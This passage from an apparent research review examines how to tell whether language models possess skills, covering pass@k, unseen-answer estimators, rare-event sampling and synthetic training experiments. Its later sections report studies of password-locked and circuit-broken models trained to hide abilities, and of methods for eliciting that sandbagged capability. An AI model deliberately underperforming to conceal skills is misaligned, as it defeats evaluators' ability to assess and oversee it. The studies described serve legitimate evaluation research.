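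For one particular answer, the Good–Turing estimate is less useful than the simple bound of 3/n after n failures. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviews a guarantee that the estimate's error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which still allows an error of several percentage points after 1,024 samples. The simple bound after 1,024 failures is 0.29%. Good–Turing is more useful for measuring whether a model still produces new answers.

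The result depends on which outputs count as the same. Two chains of thought are almost never identical, so comparing complete texts would put the chance of a new output at nearly 100%, even if the ideas were repetitive. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) notes that counting paraphrases separately inflates the number of outputs seen once. The distinction matters for RLVR because Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-Qwen-32B had more uncertainty over individual tokens than its base model, but less variety in its final answers. The entropy of the answers fell from the equivalent of 5.0 equally common answers per problem to 1.8.

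A related formula, Chao1, estimates how many different outputs exist in total. It adds f₁²/(2f₂) to the number already seen, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of outputs seen once and twice. In the example this gives 5 + 9/2, or about ten different answers.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used a refined Good–Turing estimator to estimate how many mathematical theorems language models know. They asked each model for 20 theorems per query, in up to 30,000 queries, checked the names against reference sites and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems would appear with 100 times as many queries.

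| Model | Theorems seen | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-V3-70B-instruct | 1,432 | 1,706 |
| ChatGPT-3.5-turbo | 868 | 1,064 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 100 | 515 |

ChatGPT-4o produced fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 but was estimated to know more. Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge, although seven of the nine models named at least 59% of the theorems they were estimated to know.

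Extrapolating by a factor of 100 makes the totals sensitive to small errors. The estimator adds and subtracts multiples of the numbers of theorems seen once, twice, three times and so on. In one setting Li and colleagues considered, each additional theorem seen once adds about 8 to the estimated number of unseen theorems, each one seen twice subtracts 26, and each one seen three times adds 52. Wrongly merging a few names could therefore shift the estimate by dozens.

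The method also measures whether a model can name a theorem, which requires recalling it but not proving it. For reasoning, researchers could instead count the distinct correct approaches a model finds to a problem, but they would have to decide when two solutions use the same approach. They would also have nothing to count if the model had produced no correct solution.

### Estimating rare success rates without brute force

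If a model rarely succeeds, estimating its success rate by direct sampling takes many samples. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) gives an example from robotics that involves rare failures. A robot with a failure rate of 0.036% fails about once in 2,800 trials, so estimating that rate to within about 10% would require about 100 failures, or about 280,000 trials.

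Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by sampling from a distribution in which the event is more common, then correcting for the difference. To estimate a base model's success rate, one could sample from its RLVR version and weight each correct response by its probability under the base model divided by its probability under the RLVR model. Suppose the models differ only at one decisive token, which has a probability of one in a million in the base model and 50% in the RLVR model. Of 100 RLVR samples, about 50 would succeed, each with a weight of 0.000002. Dividing the sum of these weights by 100 gives an estimated success rate of one in a million for the base model. Estimating this rate by sampling from the base model directly would take millions of attempts.

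Real models differ at many tokens, and the correction multiplies the ratios from every token. If the logarithm of the ratio varies independently by about 0.2 per token, then over 1,000 tokens the weights typically vary by a factor of more than 500 in either direction. A few responses then dominate the estimate. It will also usually be too low if the base model has correct methods that the RLVR model has almost stopped using, which are the methods at issue in a dispute about lost coverage.

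Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. A one in a million success could be split into six stages, each with a one in ten chance given the stage before. With 1,000 samples per stage, the estimated success rate has a relative error of about 23%. Direct sampling would need about 18 million full attempts to match that error, while splitting needs 6,000 partial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a method of this kind to estimate how often unusual inputs trigger a particular next token. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no examples of the rarest events and so estimates their probability as zero.

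Splitting needs a score that shows how close an unfinished response is to success. The ideal score is the probability of success from that point on. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that before the first token, this score equals the probability being estimated, so computing it means solving the original problem. Researchers therefore have to approximate the score, which is especially hard in mathematics because a solution can look promising until one wrong step near the end.

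Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activations to score roughly how likely unfinished responses seem to reach the rare event. Their method samples only from the original model, but regularly shifts effort towards the responses with higher scores. Methods of this type keep the estimate correct on average by dividing a response's weight among its copies. If an unfinished response with a weight of 1% becomes ten copies, each copy carries 0.1%. A poor score therefore wastes samples and makes the estimate noisier, but doesn't bias it.

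In safety-related tests, the method estimated the probabilities of rare events more efficiently and reliably than direct sampling. For a base model on a hard mathematics problem, it could help distinguish a success rate of one in 100,000 from one in 10 million, which 1,024 ordinary samples can't do. The estimate would still count correct answers reached by luck, so someone would have to read the successful responses the method found.

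## Experiments where the skill is known to be present or absent

To test how well pass@k detects a skill, researchers need models known to have or lack it. A high score from a model without the skill is a false positive, and a low score from a model with it is a false negative. Researchers can't count these errors in benchmark studies, because nobody knows exactly what the models learned in pretraining. Some researchers have therefore trained small models entirely on data they generated themselves, while others have trained capable models to hide a skill.

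### Word problems with a known structure

In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models with 100 million parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated arithmetic problems. Each problem starts as a graph showing which quantities depend on which others. The generator fills in numbers and writes the graph as a word problem set in a zoo, a school or a film festival. The number of arithmetic operations sets the difficulty, and in the main experiment pretraining included only problems with 2 to 10 operations.

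The solutions have a fixed form, in which each step names a quantity and calculates it from earlier ones. In one example, the task is to find the number of public high schools in a city. In the solution, this number is x and the city has 2x + 18 schools in total. Setting this equal to the stated total of 22 gives x = 2. A program turns the model's solution back into a graph and compares it with the original. A sample may include extra steps, but it counts as correct only if the final answer is right and every required quantity is present, depends on the right quantities and has the right value.

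| Operations | In pretraining | Base model's pass@128 | Effect of RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–10 | Yes | Nearly 100% | Raises pass@1 but not pass@128 |
| 11–14 | No | Above zero | Raises pass@128 if training uses 11–14 operations |
| 15–20 | No | Near zero | Raises pass@128 if training uses 11–14 operations |

The first row supports Yue and colleagues' reading. The base model had learned to solve these problems, step-checked pass@128 detected that ability, and RL only made success more frequent. The last row is weaker evidence that pass@128 detects the absence of a skill, since Zhang and colleagues chose that range partly because the base model's pass@128 was close to zero there. A model with a low pass@128 could also still succeed at much larger k.

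Zhang and colleagues report pass@k only with the step check, so their results don't show how much higher the scores would be if a correct final answer were enough. The difference could be large, since an answer like 2 is easy to guess. Scoring the same samples both ways would measure the false positives that benchmark studies have to estimate with human readers or language-model judges.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the two scores would differ. When Zhang and colleagues added a reward for correct steps to the reward for correct answers, step-checked pass@1 on the hardest problems rose by 4–5%, and the solutions had fewer structural errors. This suggests that with answer rewards alone, the model still reached some correct answers through unsound reasoning. But a reward for each step also gives the model more information to learn from, so the scores could have improved even if none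 of the earlier correct answers were lucky.

### Seeing a skill and learning it

Researchers who control the training data know what a model has seen, but not exactly what it has learned. In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on zoo problems with 2 to 20 operations, while any school problems had only 2. They then applied RL to an equal mix of zoo and school problems of every length. When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the model still failed on longer school problems after RL. When they made up 1%, it succeeded even on school problems with 20 operations.

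A share of 0.1% amounts to roughly 10 million tokens, so the school setting appeared many times in the failing model's training data. The content of those tokens also mattered. When the 0.1% consisted of school problems of every length, RL on zoo problems alone produced substantial gains on school problems. In both cases, the researcher knows exactly what the training data contained but still has to decide whether the model had the skill before RL.

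Another result could count as a false negative of pass@k, depending on how the skill is defined. A model had learned long zoo problems and two-operation school problems, and the school problems made up 1% of pretraining. Including about 20,000 school problems in its RL training raised its pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points, so the score must have started below 24%. That low score was a false negative if the skill is long arithmetic reasoning, which the model already had, but RL may have taught the skill if it is long reasoning about schools.

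Generated data can also expose false positives from memorisation. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote fictional biographies and tested whether models could combine facts stored in their weights with new facts in the prompt. Models trained directly on the combined task reached 90% accuracy on familiar facts and reasoning paths, but only 18% on new ones. A benchmark that overlapped with the training data would therefore have overstated how well these models could combine facts. Models trained with RL did better on new cases, but only if they had first learned each part separately.

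A program can also show which kinds of problem a model solves. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, represented solutions to Countdown, the number task that Zhou and Li also used, as trees of operations. The expression (a + b) × (c − d) gives a balanced tree, since its two halves can be worked out separately, while a − (b × (c + d)) gives a deep tree that leans to the right. Models learned the shallow balanced trees first and kept struggling with right-leaning ones. A single pass@k score averages over these differences, so a model with a high score may still lack one of the skills the benchmark is meant to test.

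### Skills hidden behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) started with models that had a skill and trained them not to show it. They fine-tuned each model to give good answers if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. In the coding experiment, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters learned to write programs as bad as those of Pythia-1B. The researchers then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

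On tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on one good solution was often enough to recover most of the lost performance, and 512 solutions were not much better than four. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because each solution was a single multiple-choice answer. With enough solutions, accuracy on code, mathematics and MMLU came close to the level with the password. On a fourth task, which was to explain mistakes in programs, accuracy stayed well below that level unless the solutions came from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate.

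Greenblatt and colleagues graded one answer per problem at temperature zero, so they did not test whether pass@k at large k would have found the hidden skills. They also tried to unlock the models with RL, which can only reinforce correct answers that the locked model samples. Large-k sampling would therefore probably have exposed the skill in the models that RL could unlock. RL recovered most of the performance on code and on explaining mistakes when the imitated model was good enough. It did worse on mathematics when the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which rarely solved the problems.

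One variant is a much clearer false negative for pass@k. Without the password, it produced tokens from a fixed random distribution. RL had no good answers to reinforce, except in one unexplained case where accuracy rose above chance. Yet fine-tuning on demonstrations still unlocked the model, with only slightly more of them than usual. Sampling this model on a coding problem would give practically zero coverage at any feasible k, the same as for a model that had never learned to program.

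### Fine-tuning as a test of possession

These results suggest that, instead of drawing thousands of samples, evaluators can fine-tune the model on a few demonstrations and check whether it then does the task reliably. The test works even if the model never shows the skill when sampled, and it can restore a skill that a poor prompt or an unfamiliar answer format had hidden. It requires access to the weights and good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues used demonstrations from the mediocre Llama-7B, the locked models ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below their own best, however many demonstrations they received.

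Later work shows that fine-tuning can also miss a hidden skill. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) compared several methods on four Mistral models. Two were password-locked, and two had undergone circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations to stop it from producing certain outputs. The table gives each method's accuracy in percent. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added parameters.

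| Model | Start of the answer supplied | Five examples in the prompt | LoRA fine-tuning | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base | 57 | 58 | 39 | 28 |
| Password-locked, instruction-tuned | 50 | 51 | 21 | 18 |
| Circuit-broken, base | 61 | 27 | 55 | 58 |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25 | 28 | 34 | 29 |

On the password-locked models, five examples in the prompt recovered far more than fine-tuning. On the circuit-broken base model, fine-tuning recovered about twice as much as the five examples. Fine-tuning results also varied considerably between runs, with a spread of about 12 points for LoRA on the password-locked base model. Failed fine-tuning therefore doesn't prove that a skill is absent, and a good test would try several methods and count the best result.

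The first column shows that supplying the beginning of the answer raised accuracy to 50% or more on three of the four models, without changing their weights. Pass@k with an ordinary prompt could therefore miss a skill because the model almost never begins its answer that way.

### How much training still counts as revealing

Fine-tuning on enough demonstrations can teach a model something it never knew. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) notes that good demonstrations may pass on behaviour that the model would not have produced by itself. Prompts can also supply a capability. Greenblatt and colleagues say that a model has a capability if it shows it under some reasonable prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. A reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate like a professional, but couldn't include a French–English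 dictionary. Demonstrations can fall anywhere between these two examples.

Counting demonstrations is a poor way to draw the line, because one long solution can contain far more information than one multiple-choice answer. A text of 1,000 tokens with a perplexity of 1.2 carries about 260 bits, while the answer to a four-option question carries only two bits for a model that considers all options equally likely. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information the model absorbs:

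excess description length = bits needed to encode the n training answers as learning proceeds − n × average bits per new answer after training.

The number of bits needed to encode an answer is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The first term uses the probability the model gave each answer just before training on it. The difference is large if the model improved a lot but needed to train on many answers it had given low probability.

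Suppose two models start by guessing among four options, at 2 bits per answer, and both end at 0.2 bits, a probability of about 87% for the right option. The first model makes the whole improvement after five answers, so its excess description length is 5 × 1.8 = 9 bits. The second improves steadily over 5,000 answers, so its excess averages 0.9 bits per answer and totals 4,500 bits. The two models are equally accurate before training and equally accurate after it, but the first started much closer to having the skill.

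*Bits That Count* applies this measure to real language models and reports that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits from a single example were enough to recover a large part of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* limits the number of trained parameters instead. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and its fully fine-tuned version, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. Ten parameters stored at 16 bits each can hold at most 160 bits, which leaves little room for a complicated new skill.

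However, some of this improvement may come from learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues show with a simple model that format learning can produce a large early gain, and they recommend scoring only the tokens that contain the answer. They also point out that a single example can settle which of many possible rules applies. A model that already knows how to reverse words might need one example to learn that the task is reversal. One example might also be enough for a model that had never reversed a word but could work out the procedure from it. Both would absorb little information, although only the first had the skill beforehand. The measure also depends on the training method, so a threshold in bits set for one method may not suit another.

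Transfer to other subjects is more convincing evidence that a skill was already there. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned password-locked models on demonstrations from one subject and tested them on others. This usually recovered as much performance as training on demonstrations from all subjects, even when each subject had its own password, although results on MMLU varied. Demonstrations in one subject can't teach the facts needed in another, so the model must already have had that knowledge. Transfer between similar subjects is less conclusive because a method learned from algebra problems may also help with number theory.

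A comparison with a model that lacks the skill helps too. The weak models in the password experiments allow a rough one. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-1B on the strong model's answers to a tenth of the problems, about 380 for code and 1,250 for mathematics, yet it remained much weaker than the strong model. By contrast, one demonstration often restored most of the locked model's performance, so the demonstration can hardly have supplied the whole skill. A model of the same size as the locked model that had learned everything except the skill would allow a more exact comparison.

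### Controls that should fail

An untrained model is the most obvious negative control for pass@k. It should score zero on any task that requires a skill, and a higher score would point to a faulty grader or a task that is too easy to pass. But it is a weak baseline, because it produces nearly random tokens and rarely writes an answer in the required form. Its failure therefore doesn't show how well a model could do by guessing sensible numbers.

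Researchers should define "untrained", because a model described that way can still contain some learned information. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026), a study unrelated to pass@k, the untrained models have random weights inside their main processing blocks but keep the trained values that convert tokens into numbers. Researchers should also use several random starting points. In *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language models with brain recordings, models trained on stories seemed to match some recordings better than models with random weights did. However, none of these differences was statistically significant in an analysis that accounted for variation among the random models and corrected for the number of tests.

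A very small trained model is a more demanding control, because it has learned what answers look like. Pythia-160M, which reached high coverage on MATH, was effectively such a control, though not labeled as one. If a small model and a large one are given the same prompts and sampled the same number of times, only the large model's lead is evidence of a skill the small one lacks. This comparison is too strict if the small model also has a little of the skill. Fine-tuning the small model on problems with shuffled answers can avoid this, because the model learns the format and the common answers but nothing about how to solve them.

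Researchers can get another control from the same samples by marking each model's answers against the key for a different problem. If a model working on Problem 3 gives the answer to Problem 8, the match is luck. On an AIME benchmark with 30 problems, each set of samples can be marked against 29 wrong keys. The average coverage across those keys estimates what the model would achieve at the same k by guessing in its usual way. This estimate may be too low, since a model usually guesses numbers that suit the problem it has read. It also doesn't account for correct answers that the model recalls rather than works out.

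Negative controls test only for false positives. The password-locked model that produced random tokens would score like an untrained model even though it has the skill, so a score no better than the control's does not prove that the skill is absent.

### From artificial tasks to large models

Zhang and colleagues' models had a vocabulary of 2,200 tokens and were trained on only one way of writing solutions. A large base model is trained on many kinds of text, and its reasoning may be correct without following the expected steps. A checker that requires particular intermediate quantities suits a model trained on that format, but would reject valid shortcuts by other models.

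Password locks may also make hidden skills unusually easy to recover. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the models to perform well whenever the password was present, so the good behaviour was probably easier to bring out than a skill a base model rarely uses. They tested part of this concern with small models that had to apply sequences of simple functions to four numbers. Models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked afterwards, though still only a small number. The researchers warn that their results are weaker evidence about skills that nobody hid on purpose, which are usually the ones at issue in the dispute over RLVR.

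Artificial experiments have also produced conflicting results. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025), RL taught a model to combine functions that it already knew separately. In *Select and Improve* (2026), which used a different kind of arithmetic, the model could do the individual steps, but RL on problems that chained them together brought no improvement unless earlier fine-tuning had included some two-part problems. Similarly, *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) trained instruction-tuned models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and found that practice on single steps did not reliably carry over to combined tasks, whereas practice on combined tasks did. A base model that can do every step separately may therefore fail a long problem because it can't combine them.

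Some results from larger models fit the synthetic findings on combining skills. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined ordinary training problems so that the answer to one became part of the next. Models with 4 to 30 billion parameters were trained on pairs and tested on chains of three. The 4-billion-parameter model averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after RL on single problems, and the 30-billion-parameter model averaged 78%, compared with 58%. But these scores are averages over eight samples, so they don't show whether the models trained on single problems would have caught up at large k.
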